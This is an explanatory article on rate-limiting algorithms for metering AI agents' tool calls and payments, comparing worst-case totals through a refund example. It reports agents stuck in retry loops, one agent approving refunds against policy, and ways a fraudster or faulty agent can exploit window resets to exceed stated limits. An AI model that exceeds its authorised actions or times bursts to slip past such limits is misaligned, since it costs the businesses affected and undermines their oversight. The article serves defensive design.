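# Token bucket, leaky bucket and sliding-window algorithms for metering agent actions

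## What a limit on agent actions counts, and how limits are compared

A rate limiter, or limiter, is a program that counts what another program does and admits, delays or refuses each new action according to the count. Web services use limiters to stop a single customer from overloading a server. Companies now also put them in front of AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions that search a database, send an email or move money.

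The usual algorithms come from packet networks, where a sender that transmits too fast can crowd out others. Jonathan Turner described one of the best known, the leaky bucket, in 1986. In the 1990s a version of it entered the standards for ATM (Asynchronous Transfer Mode), a technology that carries calls and data in small cells of equal size. Le Boudec and Thiran explain in *Network Calculus*, a textbook on worst-case guarantees in data networks, that this version determines which traffic conforms to the agreed limits. Web APIs, the interfaces through which programs call each other's services, came later, and *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martínez Ruiz and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes rate limiting as a widespread practice there, typically in the form "10 requests per second".

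A customer service agent that issues $50 refunds under a limit of 100 refunds per 24 hours can nominally pay out $5,000 a day. The actual maximum depends on the counting algorithm, because the limit leaves open when the 24 hours start and how past refunds stop counting.

### Why agents need limits

An agent that issues refunds by mistake does so faster than a clerk would. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, points out that agents' actions are also more correlated than those of the people they replace, because the models behind them had similar training. A fault in one agent may therefore appear in many at once.

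Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes a case reported by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. An accounting agent at a financial-services company hit a corrupted value in a ledger, and the formatting tool it called failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and running up a bill of about $50,000. Churchill writes on a vendor's site and repeats the story second-hand, so the details call for some caution, but a little over four calls a second is an ordinary pace for software. At that pace the refund agent would use up its 100 refunds in 24 seconds, and without a limiter it would pay out $750,000 within the hour.

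Agents also repeat themselves after failures in controlled tests. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) measured how often an agent called the same tool with identical arguments more than once during a task. Google's Gemini-3-Flash did so in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks when it planned step by step. With a longer planning horizon, the share fell to 1.9% on one and 5.9% on the other, so repetition depends heavily on how developers build the agent. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a test environment for scientific tool use, examined 6,617 errors and found a 64.3% share of identical repetitions, which it reports as a "loop escape" rate of 35.7%.

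Some of these loops are programming mistakes. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects for loops that might never end and found 74 potential cases. Of these, 47 involved missing limits on retries, tool calls or conversations between agents. In one project, the planner keeps requesting a plan from the model until the output has the right format, with no limit on the number of tries.

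A payment service may carry out a refund and then time out before confirming it, so an agent that retries may pay the refund twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents that simply retry after this kind of unclear failure often repeat actions that had already succeeded, and that checking the outside state first reduces the problem. A limiter does not prevent the double payment, but it counts both payments and so limits how many can be made.

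Small actions add up even when nothing has gone wrong. An ordinary permission check considers one call at a time, so if it lets an agent issue a $50 refund, it will allow the ten-thousandth refund as well as the first. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), a proposal for shared risk accounts across fleets of agents, contrasts access control with a budget, which can deny a permitted action because it would overdraw the total, a rule that no per-call check can express.

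A limit does not replace a permission check. *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (Amla, 2026) mentions a customer service agent that began approving refunds in violation of company policy. A limit of 100 refunds a day would have capped the number of bad refunds, but the company would still have needed another control to tell them from good ones.

### The parts of a limiter

Every limiter has a key, a unit, some stored state and a rule for the decision.

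A limiter counts actions against a key, which can be an agent, a user, a payment card, or some combination. Polli and colleagues mention servers that divide their capacity per user, per application or per resource. The choice of key can matter more than the number in the rule. If a limit of 100 refunds a day is keyed to the agent, ten copies of the refund agent can issue 1,000 a day between them. Keying the limit to the card hardly restrains the agent, since it could send 100 refunds to each of a thousand cards.

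The unit is what the limiter counts. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime system for agents, keeps budgets for tool calls, model calls, bytes read and written, and processor time, among others. Many operators budget in tokens, the fragments of text that model providers charge for. But a tool call that uses no model tokens, such as a refund, doesn't count against a token budget, so *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a design for protecting agents against resource exhaustion, gives tool calls separate counters. A token budget would stop an agent that generates a lot of text before one that gives out a lot in refunds. If refunds varied in size, the sensible unit would be dollars, with a limit of $5,000 per 24 hours. When every refund is $50, that limit is the same as 100 refunds per 24 hours.

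The stored state is whatever the limiter keeps for each key between actions. Depending on the algorithm, it may be a count, a list of times, or the level of a "bucket" that empties with use and refills steadily. A server typically has a small, fixed set of policies and a large, changing collection of states (*There is an IETF draft that aims to standardize RateLimit header*, 2026). For example, a refund policy that limits each of 10,000 agents separately requires 10,000 stored states.

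A limiter has to decide whether to admit, delay or refuse an action before the action happens. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalog of 63 budget overruns by agents, reports that several production guards check only after the agent has issued a call, so they let one excess call through.

The Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of packages that Microsoft introduced in April 2026, has all of these parts. It intercepts agents' actions before they execute. In the examples in Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a developer calls a `check` function with the agent and session identifiers, which together form the key, and the number of tokens the request requires, normally 1. A token here is a permit to act, not a unit of text. The function looks up how many tokens remain for that key, then lets the request pass or raises an error.

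### Caps that never refill and limits that do

Microsoft's *Rate Limiting*, another chapter of the toolkit's documentation, presents two approaches that are easy to confuse. The first, `max_tool_calls`, is a single number in a policy file. The tutorial sets it to 3, and the sample program allows the first three calls and denies the next two. This number is a lifetime cap, meaning a total for a task, session or credential that never refills.

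The second approach, `TokenBucket`, starts with 3 tokens, uses one for each request it allows and regains one per second, up to the maximum of 3. If five requests arrive at once, it allows three and denies two, as before, but a second later it can allow another. Over a full minute it can allow about 63 requests, while the lifetime cap still allows only 3.

Microsoft recommends the cap to limit an agent's total number of actions, and the bucket to protect a service from too many calls per second. According to the tutorial, developers often use both in production. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a study of attacks that inflate agents' bills, tests similar caps, using presets that end a session after 10, 15 or 30 tool calls, alongside separate cutoffs on cost.

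In the tutorial's first approach, the evaluator, which applies the policy file, does not enforce `max_tool_calls`. Microsoft describes the setting as metadata that the developer's application must read and enforce, and the sample code does this with a counter in a loop. A team that only writes the number into its policy file therefore has no cap on tool calls. The sample counter also starts from zero whenever the program starts, so a restarted agent gets another three calls unless the developer stores the count somewhere that survives a restart.

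The refund limit refills, so even if it were enforced perfectly, it would allow 100 refunds a day, or 36,500 a year, totaling $1,825,000. A lifetime cap of 500 refunds would limit losses to $25,000 however long the agent ran. But it wouldn't limit how fast the agent issued them. At the accounting agent's speed, all 500 could go out in two minutes.

### The worst-case total

A limit of "100 refunds per 24 hours" doesn't require the agent to spread its refunds evenly, even though it works out to about 4.2 an hour, or one every 14.4 minutes. Polli and colleagues warn that when the window is long, a client may use most of its quota in a much shorter interval, by chance or on purpose. Their draft also leaves the choice of algorithm to each server, so two servers could announce the same quota of 100 refunds and the same window of 86,400 seconds, yet admit very different totals.

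A fair comparison therefore needs a figure that does not depend on how the agent happens to behave. The worst-case total, A(T), is the most actions the limiter can admit in any stretch of time of length T, wherever the stretch starts. Write N(s, t] for the number of actions the limiter admits after time s and up to and including time t. Then

A(T) = max N(s, s + T],

where the maximum runs over every starting time s and every pattern of requests the agent could send.

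| Symbol | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| L | most actions per period in the stated limit | 100 refunds |
| W | length of that period | 24 hours |
| b | burst size: the most actions a bucket admits at once | the operator's choice |
| r | refill rate: how many actions' worth of capacity a bucket regains per unit of time | about 4.2 an hour, if the operator sets it to L/W |
| T | length of the stretch of time in question | any |
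| A(T) | worst-case total over a stretch of length T | depends on the algorithm |

A(T) multiplied by $50 is the most money that can leave in time T. If staff need an hour to notice a fault and switch the agent off, A(1 hour) measures the exposure. A(24 hours) shows whether the limiter strictly keeps to the stated limit, which requires A(W) ≤ L. Some standard algorithms fail this test, with A(W) about twice L.

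The maximum has to cover every starting time because losses can span two calendar days. Suppose the log shows 60 refunds on Monday evening and another 60 early on Tuesday morning. Counting from midnight to midnight gives 60 on each day, well under the limit, but counting from Monday noon to Tuesday noon gives 120. A fault can begin at any hour, and a fraudster who can extract refunds from the agent can choose the hour. To check a log, it is enough to count the refunds in the stretch of length T ending at each refund, since any other stretch can be moved earlier until it ends on its last refund without losing any.

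Network engineers have long worked with bounds of this form. Le Boudec and Thiran describe a flow of traffic by a function R(t), the amount of data up to time t. In their Definition 1.2.1, a function α is an "arrival curve" for the flow if

R(t) − R(s) ≤ α(t − s) for all s ≤ t.

The condition applies to overlapping intervals, and so to every starting time. If we count refunds instead of bits, A is an arrival curve for whatever the limiter admits. It is also the smallest arrival curve that works for every pattern of requests, because for each T some pattern reaches A(T), and a curve that is lower at T would fail for that pattern.

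Both of Microsoft's approaches have a counterpart in the textbook. A constant curve, α(t) = b, limits the sender to b in total, which is a lifetime cap. The curve α(t) = rt + b describes a bucket, which allows b at once and no more than r per unit of time over the long run. For the tutorial's bucket, with b = 3 and r = 1 per second, this curve gives the limit of 63 requests in a minute.

The interval (s, t] excludes its first instant and includes its last, so two consecutive intervals never count the same action twice. If the agent issues a refund exactly every 14.4 minutes, a 24-hour interval contains 100 refunds under this convention, whereas an interval that includes both ends can contain 101. The difference can be much larger if the agent issues many refunds at a single instant, so a comparison of algorithms must use one convention throughout.

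Rounding adds a smaller discrepancy, because capacity refills continuously but refunds are counted in whole numbers. For a bucket with b = 1 and r = 100 per 24 hours, the formula rT + b gives 101 for a full day, but a 24-hour interval that excludes one endpoint never contains more than 100 refunds. Le Boudec and Thiran make the same correction for packets of constant size. When one endpoint is excluded, totals from such formulas are right to within one action, or $50 in the refund example.

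## Fixed windows and the double burst at the reset

The simplest way to enforce 100 refunds per 24 hours is to count refunds from midnight and return the count to zero at the next midnight. A period with a set start and end, such as a calendar day, is a fixed window. For each key the limiter stores a count and a reset time, and it runs these steps whenever the agent requests a refund:

```
if now >= reset_time:
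    count = 0
    reset_time = the next midnight
if count < L:
    count = count + 1
    admit the refund
else:
    refuse the refund
```

With L = 100, the limiter allows the first 100 refunds on Monday and refuses any more until Tuesday. The first request of the new day triggers the reset, so nothing has to run at midnight.

GitHub (2021) published the limiter behind its API, which keeps the same two values, a count and a reset time. An earlier version stored them in a cache alongside other data. When the cache filled up, it sometimes discarded both values, so some customers got a fresh allowance too early. Sometimes only the reset time was lost, and the customer kept the old count but got a later reset. An agent that had used up its allowance would then have to wait longer.

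### Why operators choose fixed windows

A fixed window needs very little memory because its two numbers take up the same space whether the limit is 100 or 100 million. If every window starts at midnight, one number is enough, because the limiter can put the date in the counter's name and start a new counter each day. *Build 5 Rate Limiters with Redis* (Johnston, 2026) describes this approach for Redis, a database that many limiters use to store their counts. PyrateLimiter, a Python library, doesn't save memory this way because it stores one entry per action even for its fixed window.

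Counting is also one of the easiest operations for a database that many servers share. Desgats explains in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* that Cloudflare, which runs a network in front of other companies' websites, could only read a value, write it or add to it in one step. Those operations are enough to implement a fixed window. Desgats considers the algorithm "actually not that bad", but Cloudflare later modified it because regular spikes of traffic could get through.

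Fixed windows are easy to understand, too. An operator can tell a customer how many requests remain and when the count returns to zero. GitHub sends the reset time with its responses, and some customers watch it closely enough to have reported that it varied by one second. Calendar windows also suit bookkeeping, since a finance team can add up the refunds dated Tuesday and compare the total with the limit. PyrateLimiter recommends fixed windows for mirroring an outside quota that resets at a set time, such as midnight UTC (Coordinated Universal Time). An agent that calls a service with such a quota should reset its own count when the service does.

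The drawback users notice first is the wait for the reset. *Rate Limiting, Cells, and GCRA* (2015), an essay on limiter designs, demonstrates it on GitHub's API, which then allowed 5,000 requests an hour. A benchmarking tool used up the allowance so quickly that it had to wait another 51 minutes. fanf (2026) observes that careless clients tend to send a fast burst in every window, and *There is an IETF draft that aims to standardize RateLimit header*, by the same author, attributes this cycle of bursts and pauses to the reset. For the refund agent, the pause could do more harm than the burst. A fault at five past midnight could use up the day's 100 refunds in 24 seconds, and customers with genuine claims would then get no refunds for almost 24 hours.

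### The boundary burst

Suppose a fraudster has found a message that makes the agent issue refunds. The agent issues none on Monday until 23:59, when it issues 100. At 00:01 on Tuesday it issues 100 more. That makes 200 refunds, or $10,000, in two minutes, yet neither day is over its limit and a report of daily totals shows nothing wrong. Using a full allowance just before a reset and another just after it is called a boundary burst.

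The effect is easy to reproduce. Scrimba, a coding school, sent requests on both sides of a window boundary under a limit of 100 and got 200 through. PyrateLimiter's documentation shows how a limit of three requests per second can admit six within about 100 milliseconds.

To find the worst-case total for any length of time T, it is enough to count resets. A stretch of time that contains n resets touches n + 1 windows, and each window admits at most L actions. The first and last of n resets are (n − 1)W apart, and both must fit inside the stretch. Since the stretch excludes its first instant, (n − 1)W must be less than T. The largest n that satisfies this is ⌈T/W⌉, which means T/W rounded up to a whole number. Therefore, for any T greater than zero,

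A(T) = L(⌈T/W⌉ + 1).

The agent can reach this total by using its full allowance at the end of the first window, at any time in each middle window, and at the start of the last window.

| Length of the stretch, T | Most resets inside it | Worst-case total | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 | 200 refunds | $10,000 |
| 24 hours | 1 | 200 refunds | $10,000 |
| 24 hours and 2 minutes | 2 | 300 refunds | $15,000 |
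| 7 days | 7 | 800 refunds | $40,000 |
| 365 days | 365 | 36,600 refunds | $1,830,000 |

A fixed window can allow twice as many actions as the strict test, A(W) ≤ L, permits. A period slightly longer than one window can contain 3L actions. With a limit of 100 refunds per day, for example, an agent could issue 100 just after 23:59 on Monday, 100 during Tuesday and 100 at 00:01 on Wednesday.

Over long periods the error hardly matters. The worst-case total exceeds LT/W, the total at the steady rate, by at least one allowance but less than two, however long the period. In a year that comes to 100 extra refunds, or $5,000 on top of $1,825,000. A company can ignore the boundary burst if it wants to control its annual refund bill, but not if it relies on switching off a faulty agent within the hour, because A(1 hour) is $10,000 instead of the $5,000 that the stated limit suggests.

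A faulty agent can produce a boundary burst without knowing when the window resets. Suppose it gets stuck in a loop at 23:30 on Monday, uses up that day's allowance within half a minute and keeps retrying. The limiter refuses every attempt until midnight and then admits another 100. If staff take an hour to stop the agent, it uses a second allowance whenever the fault begins in the last hour of the day. For faults at random times, the chance of this is one in 24. If staff take eight hours, the chance is one in three.

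A shared reset time also synchronizes the agents in a fleet. Polli and colleagues warn that if a daily quota resets at, say, 18:00, all clients are likely to return then. Ten copies of the refund agent, each with its own limit and the same midnight reset, could issue 2,000 refunds worth $100,000 within minutes.

### Starting the window at the first request

Many limiters start a window when the first request arrives, rather than at a calendar boundary, and end it a fixed time later. GitHub's script and the code in Johnston's tutorial both work this way, although the tutorial's text describes time as divided into set blocks.

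Voloboev, in *Biased*, argues that this makes the boundary burst a myth. Voloboev presents a Node.js package that works this way, using the example of a limit of five password attempts in ten minutes. To exploit the boundary, someone would have to try one password, wait 9 minutes and 59 seconds, try four more and then immediately try another five, which Voloboev considers improbable. But a patient attacker could easily do this, and would get nine attempts almost at once under a limit of five.

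limits' *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the documentation of another Python library, also starts its windows at the first request, and it does warn of bursts at the boundary. In its example of ten requests per minute, a request at 00:00:45 opens a window that closes at 00:01:45. A client could send nine more requests at 00:01:44 and ten at 00:01:45, getting 19 through in about a second.

In general, the first action of a window has to come early to start the clock, so it cannot join a burst at the end. That reduces the worst case by exactly one action:

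A(T) = L(⌈T/W⌉ + 1) − 1.

For the refund agent this means 199 refunds in two minutes instead of 200, a saving of $50.

Voloboev's other arguments are stronger. Users expect a fresh allowance after a reset and would be annoyed not to get one. Different clients also start their windows at different times, so their bursts don't coincide, which reduces a fleet's combined burst. If ten refund agents have resets spread over the day, in any few minutes one might issue 200 refunds while the other nine issue up to 100 each, for a total of 1,100 instead of 2,000. Over 24 hours, though, all ten can pass a reset, and the total is again about 2,000.

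### Hiding the reset time

A limiter could instead reset each agent's count at a random time of day and keep that time secret. A fraudster guessing the time would have a 1 in 720 chance of picking a two-minute stretch that contains the reset.

An agent can find the reset time to within a minute by using up its allowance and then retrying every minute until a request succeeds. If the limiter resets at the same time every day, the agent can then prepare a double burst for the next reset. Scrimba notes that an attacker can infer the length of the window just as easily. Many services, including GitHub, announce the reset time, and the draft standard by Polli and colleagues defines a header for similar information. The draft suggests adding some random variation to the announced time, but the purpose is to keep clients from all returning at once.

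Keeping the reset time secret does not change the 24-hour total. If an agent has an unused allowance and keeps trying, it can issue 100 refunds now and 100 more at the reset, whenever that comes, so it still issues 200 within 24 hours.

Choosing a new random reset time every day would stop the agent from using what it learned the day before, but it would also make the worst case worse. If the resets fell at 23:59 on Monday and 00:01 on Tuesday, the agent could use one allowance before the first reset, one between the two and one after the second, for a total of 300 refunds in a few minutes.

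### Shorter windows and lower limits

Another repair divides both numbers in the limit by k. Windows of length W/k with a limit of L/k have the same average rate, and their worst-case total is

A(T) = (L/k)(⌈kT/W⌉ + 1).

Splitting the period W into k equal windows, each with a limit of L/k, allows at most 2L/k actions around a single reset. Any period of length W can still contain up to L + L/k actions, but the excess over L shrinks as k grows. With k = 4, the refund limit becomes 25 per six hours, so the agent can issue at most 50 refunds around a reset, worth $2,500, and at most 125 in any 24 hours. With k = 20, the limit is five refunds per 72 minutes, and the agent can issue at most 10 around a reset and 105 in any 24 hours.

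Shorter windows can turn away honest customers. Suppose a delivery company loses a truck and 40 customers ask for refunds within an hour. A limit of 100 per day admits them all if the agent has issued few other refunds that day. With 25 per six hours, the limiter refuses 15 of them if the hour falls inside one window. With five per 72 minutes, it refuses at least 30, since an hour can touch no more than two windows. Yet 40 refunds is less than half of what the company was willing to pay out that day. The limits documentation therefore suggests using a short window alongside the long one, not in place of it.

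An operator can also keep the daily window and halve the limit. With 50 refunds per calendar day, no 24-hour stretch contains more than 100, so the original promise holds. But the limiter then refuses the 51st refund on every busy day, even though the company was prepared to pay 100 refunds a day.

The operator can also accept the burst. Scrimba considers a fixed window of 100 requests defensible if the service can handle 200 at once. For refunds, the simplest algorithm may be good enough if the company can afford to lose $10,000 in two minutes and whoever approves the limit has seen that larger figure.

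### Resets in payment tools for agents

People who give an agent a payment card may never learn which algorithm enforces its limit. Stripe, a payments company, lets businesses issue cards for agents. According to its guide *Issuing for agents*, a spending limit applies either per transaction or "over a rolling period", which suggests that a monthly limit covers any month-long stretch. But the guide later refers to blocking purchases "until the next period resets", which describes a fixed window.

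Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* is more specific: "All date-based intervals start at midnight UTC." This page defines the setting, so it is probably the better guide to how the cards behave. Under its rule, the limits are fixed windows.

The guide for agents includes a sample card with a limit of $1,000 a month and $100 per purchase. If the monthly interval starts on the first of the month, the agent can make ten $100 purchases at 23:59 UTC on January 31 and ten more at 00:01 on February 1, spending $2,000 in two minutes. The limit per purchase only makes the agent split the money into more payments. Stripe also adds up spending with a delay of up to 30 seconds, so a fast agent might exceed $2,000.

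Because February is short, the agent can even spend $3,000 in less than 30 days on a card with a $1,000 monthly limit. It can spend $1,000 on the last evening of January, $1,000 during February and $1,000 on the morning of March 1.

If a business sets no limit, Stripe applies a default of $500 a day to a new card, which allows $1,000 of spending around the reset at midnight UTC. In San Francisco that is 4 p.m. in winter and 5 p.m. in summer, during or just after the working day. A business that needs a rolling limit can count the charges itself, because Stripe asks the business's software to approve or decline each purchase. By default, Stripe waits only two seconds for a response before applying the card's default rules.

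MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, describes its resets more plainly. Its users can sign a delegation, which lets another account spend from theirs under set conditions, and AI agents can ask users for permissions of this kind. MetaMask's *Caveats reference* lists the conditions, including a periodic transfer limit with an amount, a period in seconds and a start date. The allowance resets at the start of each period, and unspent allowance does not carry over.

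In an example from MetaMask's *Use spending limit scopes*, Alice lets Bob spend 10 USDC a day (USDC is a digital token designed to be worth one dollar). According to the explanation, the limit resets at the beginning of the next day, but the sample code sets the start date to the moment Alice creates the delegation. If she creates it at 15:20, Bob's allowance resets at 15:20 every day, so he can spend 10 USDC just before then and another 10 just after. Base, a blockchain network, offers agents a similar permission whose allowance resets every period.

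Discarding the unused allowance at each reset limits the damage. If it carried over, Bob could leave the account alone for 30 days and then take 300 USDC at once. Because it doesn't, he can take at most 20 USDC around a reset. Discarding it may also tempt an agent to spend what is left just before the period ends, which is the first half of a boundary burst.

Some virtual cards have rolling limits, which count each purchase for a set time from the moment the customer makes it. With a daily limit of $100, a customer who spends $20 at 7 a.m. has $80 left until 7 a.m. the next day, when the $20 becomes available again. Nothing resets at midnight, so the customer can't spend the full limit just before midnight and again just after. A rolling limit can still allow more than its stated amount, because an issuer may stop counting purchases early to allow for merchants who charge a little early.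 If purchases stop counting toward a 30-day limit six days early, a $1,000 card allows $2,000 in 30 days, though the agent would have to wait 24 days after spending the first $1,000 to spend the second.

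## Sliding windows: the exact log and the two-counter estimate

To enforce a rolling limit exactly, a limiter has to store when each past action happened. It can then count the actions in the sliding window, which is the period of length W that ends now and moves forward with the clock. The usual name for this algorithm is the sliding log. For each key the limiter keeps a list of times, and it runs these steps whenever the agent requests a refund:

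```
remove from the log every time at or before now - W
if the log holds fewer than L times:
    add now to the log
    admit the refund
else:
    refuse the refund
```

If the agent issues 100 refunds at 23:59 on Monday, the log still holds all 100 timestamps at 00:01 on Tuesday. The limiter refuses further requests until 23:59 that evening, so a boundary burst at midnight is impossible.

The limits library gets the same result by checking a single entry. Under a limit of ten requests per minute, it finds the tenth most recent request and admits a new one if that request is at least 60 seconds old or doesn't exist. In its example, a client sends one request at 00:00:10, two at 00:00:20, four at 00:00:30 and three at 00:00:50. The limiter admits a request at 00:01:11 because the tenth most recent is 61 seconds old. It refuses another at 00:01:12 because the tenth most recent is now from 00:00:20,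 only 52 seconds earlier.

### Why the log keeps to the stated limit

If a period of length W contained L + 1 refunds, the first L would all be less than W old when the agent requested the last one. The log would then hold at least L timestamps, and the limiter would refuse the request. So no period of length W can contain more than L refunds, wherever it starts, and A(W) = L.

A longer stretch splits into ⌈T/W⌉ pieces no longer than W, each with at most L refunds. The agent can reach that total by issuing L refunds at the start of the stretch and L more each time the previous batch expires. For any T greater than zero, then,

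A(T) = L⌈T/W⌉.

The exact log permits one allowance less than a fixed window does. The maximum is 100 refunds in any 24 hours instead of 200, and 36,500 in 365 days instead of 36,600. The difference matters most over short periods. If staff need eight hours to switch off a faulty agent, the log limits the loss to $5,000 whenever the fault begins. With a window that resets at midnight, one fault in three could cost $10,000.

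The log does not spread the refunds out. An agent can still issue all 100 in the first 24 seconds, and another 100 exactly a day later. *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates* (Frank, 2025) describes the same problem at Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates websites need for encrypted connections. Most of its limits covered a sliding week. Subscribers could use up a whole limit in moments by repeating the same request, and then had to wait out the rest of the week.

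Honest customers can wait longer with the exact log than with a fixed window. If a fault uses up the refund allowance at 18:00, a daily counter resets at midnight, six hours later, but the log allows no more refunds until 18:00 the next day.

### What the log costs

Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, puts memory use at 8 bytes per stored time, or 8L bytes per user, where L is the limit. For a million users with a limit of 100, that comes to 800 MB, compared with 16 MB for an algorithm that stores two numbers per user.

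A real database needs more memory because it stores more than the bare time of each entry. PyrateLimiter reports roughly 89 KB for a full log of 1,000 entries in Redis, or about 89 bytes each. At 89 bytes per entry, Guan's million users would need almost 9 GB. The refund agent would need about 9 KB, and 10,000 such agents about 89 MB, which is little memory for protecting $5,000 a day per agent. The memory depends on L and not on W, so a limit of 100 a month takes no more space than 100 a second.

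Processing the log can be the bigger burden. ClassDojo, which makes a classroom app, used a sliding log for years before replacing it. ClassDojo's *Even Better Rate Limiting* explains that removing old entries takes longer the more there are, so a flood of requests from one address slowed the limiter itself. The engineers worried that this slowdown could help an attacker overload the service. In their tests, the replacement cut the database's processor use from about 40% to about 1% under the same load. Let's Encrypt had a similar problem because it enforced its limits by counting rows in a database table that other parts of the service also needed.

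An exact log can also undercount if its entries are not unique. Many limiters keep the log in a Redis sorted set, which holds each distinct entry only once. If the entry is just the time, two refunds in the same millisecond leave one entry, and the agent can issue one more refund than the limit allows. An agent that calls several tools in parallel could easily trigger this fault. Johnston avoids it by adding a random number to each entry, and Guan suggests adding a random identifier.

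### Logging refused attempts as well

Some limiters add refused attempts to the log. ClassDojo's *Better Rate Limiting With Redis Sorted Sets* (2015) describes an early version of the company's limiter that did so as a side effect. It sent all its database commands as one batch, which prevented two servers from acting on the same old count. But it received the count only after the batch had finished, when it had already recorded the new attempt. A user who kept exceeding the limit therefore never got another action through.

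Tyk, which makes API gateways, does this by design. Its documentation calls the behavior "spike arrest." Under a limit of 3,000 requests a minute, traffic resumes only after the rate has stayed below 3,000 for a whole minute.

Logging refused attempts helps at first when a refund agent is stuck in a loop. If the log held only admitted refunds, the agent could issue another 100 after 24 hours. If it also includes refused attempts, an agent that retries four times a second can issue no more for as long as it keeps trying. After the agent is repaired, though, unless staff clear the log, customers with genuine claims get no refunds for almost 24 hours, until enough of the old attempts expire. At four attempts a second, the log also grows by 345,600 entries a day, or about 31 MB for one agent at PyrateLimiter's figure.

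Logging refusals does not lower the worst-case total. A fraudster who waits until the old refunds expire is never refused, so they still get 100 refunds every 24 hours.

Operators should check the code to see whether their log counts blocked actions. A footnote in Guan describes blocked actions as still counting, but the paper's pseudocode adds an action to the log only after allowing it.

### The two-counter estimate

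The log is expensive because it keeps every time. A cheaper algorithm, the sliding-window counter, goes back to fixed windows but keeps two counts: P for the previous window and C for the current one. If a fraction f of the current window has passed, the sliding window still covers the last 1 − f of the previous one. The limiter assumes that the same share of the previous window's actions fell in that part:

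estimate = P(1 − f) + C.

Desgats illustrates this with a limit of 50 requests per minute at Cloudflare. A client made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the current one, which began 15 seconds ago. The sliding window still covers three quarters of the previous minute, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5 requests.

Implementations differ on whether to admit the next request. The Rust library rate-net admits an action only if the estimate including it stays within the limit, so it would reject this request because 50.5 is more than 50. Johnston's script and the limits library admit an action whenever the estimate before it is below the limit, so they would allow one more.

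The formula is exact if the previous window's actions were evenly spread. Otherwise the estimate can be too high or too low. Say the refund agent issued 80 refunds on Monday and has issued 30 more by 06:00 on Tuesday. The estimate is 80 × 0.75 + 30 = 90. If all of Monday's refunds came before 06:00, the true count for the last 24 hours is 30. If they all came later, it is 110, which is over the limit.

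ClassDojo gives an example of each kind of error, with a limit of 100 requests a minute. In the first, a user makes 100 requests in the first quarter of a minute and then stops. At 1.25 minutes, all of them are at least a minute old, so an exact log would allow 100 more, but the estimate allows only 25. In the second, the user makes all 100 requests at 0.99 minutes. At 1.25 minutes, about 16 seconds later, an exact log would allow none, but the estimate again allows 25.

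The estimate also makes it harder to tell a refused agent when to try again. With an exact log, the limiter can calculate that time from the oldest entry. Johnston's two-counter script reports the time left until the current window ends, although capacity usually returns sooner. A refund agent refused at 01:00 might be told to wait 23 hours when the limiter would admit another refund within 15 minutes. An agent that follows this advice loses most of a day's capacity, which it could have kept by ignoring the advice and retrying.

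Refused attempts can count here too. Kong, another maker of API gateways, offers this as a penalty, and its *Sliding window 500 reqs per hour* states that each extra request extends the wait by about 12 minutes. That looks too high for a single request if Kong uses the usual formula. With 501 attempts in one hour, the estimate falls to 500 about seven seconds into the next hour. A 12-minute wait would require 625 attempts, 125 of them refused.

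### Cloudflare's test on ordinary traffic

Cloudflare chose the estimate because it needs few resources, and tested it on real traffic in 2017. Desgats reports that, across 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the limiter wrongly allowed or limited 0.003%, or about 12,000 requests. The estimated rate differed from the true rate by 6% on average. The limiter let through three sources that exceeded their threshold, each by less than 15%, and blocked none that were below it.

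There seems to be no newer public test on this scale, and the result still supports Cloudflare's intended use, shielding websites from floods of requests. But Cloudflare warns in its current documentation that its rules "are not designed to allow a precise number of requests", partly because the counters can lag by a few seconds. Johnston describes the estimate's error as slight, confined to rare edge cases and negligible for most apps.

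### How the estimate admits nearly twice the limit

An agent can far exceed that 15%. Suppose it issues no refunds until 23:59 on Monday and then issues 100. At midnight they become the previous window's count. After a fraction f of Tuesday, the estimate counts only 100(1 − f) of them, which leaves room for 100f new refunds. If the agent issues one refund every 14.4 minutes on Tuesday, the estimate never exceeds 100.

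| Time on Tuesday | Monday's refunds in the estimate | Refunds issued since midnight | Total since 23:59 on Monday | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | 95.8 | 4 | 104 | $5,200 |
| 06:00 | 75 | 25 | 125 | $6,250 |
| 12:00 | 50 | 50 | 150 | $7,500 |
| 18:00 | 25 | 75 | 175 | $8,750 |
| 23:58 | 0.1 | 99 | 199 | $9,950 |

All 199 refunds fall within 24 hours. The count in the table follows rate-net's stricter rule. Under the looser rule in Johnston's script, the agent can get one more refund, for a total of 200. According to the comments in rate-net's source code, a rolling window can contain at most twice the limit.

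The same reasoning covers any length of time. Take a stretch that ends when a fraction f of some window has passed, and let P be the number of actions in the window before it. The last window contributes at most L − P(1 − f), so the two together contribute at most L + fP. That is largest when P = L. Each earlier window the stretch touches adds at most L. The agent gets the most from a given length of time by starting the stretch just before a boundary, so that a full allowance costs almost no time. After that it earns L per window. To within one action,

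A(T) = L(1 + T/W).

This is also the worst-case total of a token bucket with burst size L and refill rate L/W.

Over a full day, the estimate is therefore almost as loose as a fixed window, but over an hour it is much tighter. A company that can stop a faulty agent within an hour risks about $5,200 with the estimate, compared with $10,000 with a fixed window and $5,000 with the log. Most of the excess refunds come slowly, at the average rate of 4.2 an hour, so staff have time to notice them.

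### Why ordinary traffic hides the worst case

A decision is wrong only when the estimate and the true count lie on opposite sides of the limit. Most of Cloudflare's 270,000 sources were probably far from a limit, so errors in their estimates didn't affect decisions, which would explain how an average error of 6% led to so few wrong ones. The error rate across all requests is also a poor measure of the effect on any one client. In a sample of 400 million requests, 99 extra refunds obtained by a single agent would have added 0.000025 percentage points to the error rate.

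Ordinary visitors have no reason to save their requests for the end of a window and then pace the rest, but a fraudster does. A faulty agent can produce the same pattern by accident if it keeps retrying, because it then takes each new refund as soon as the limiter allows it.

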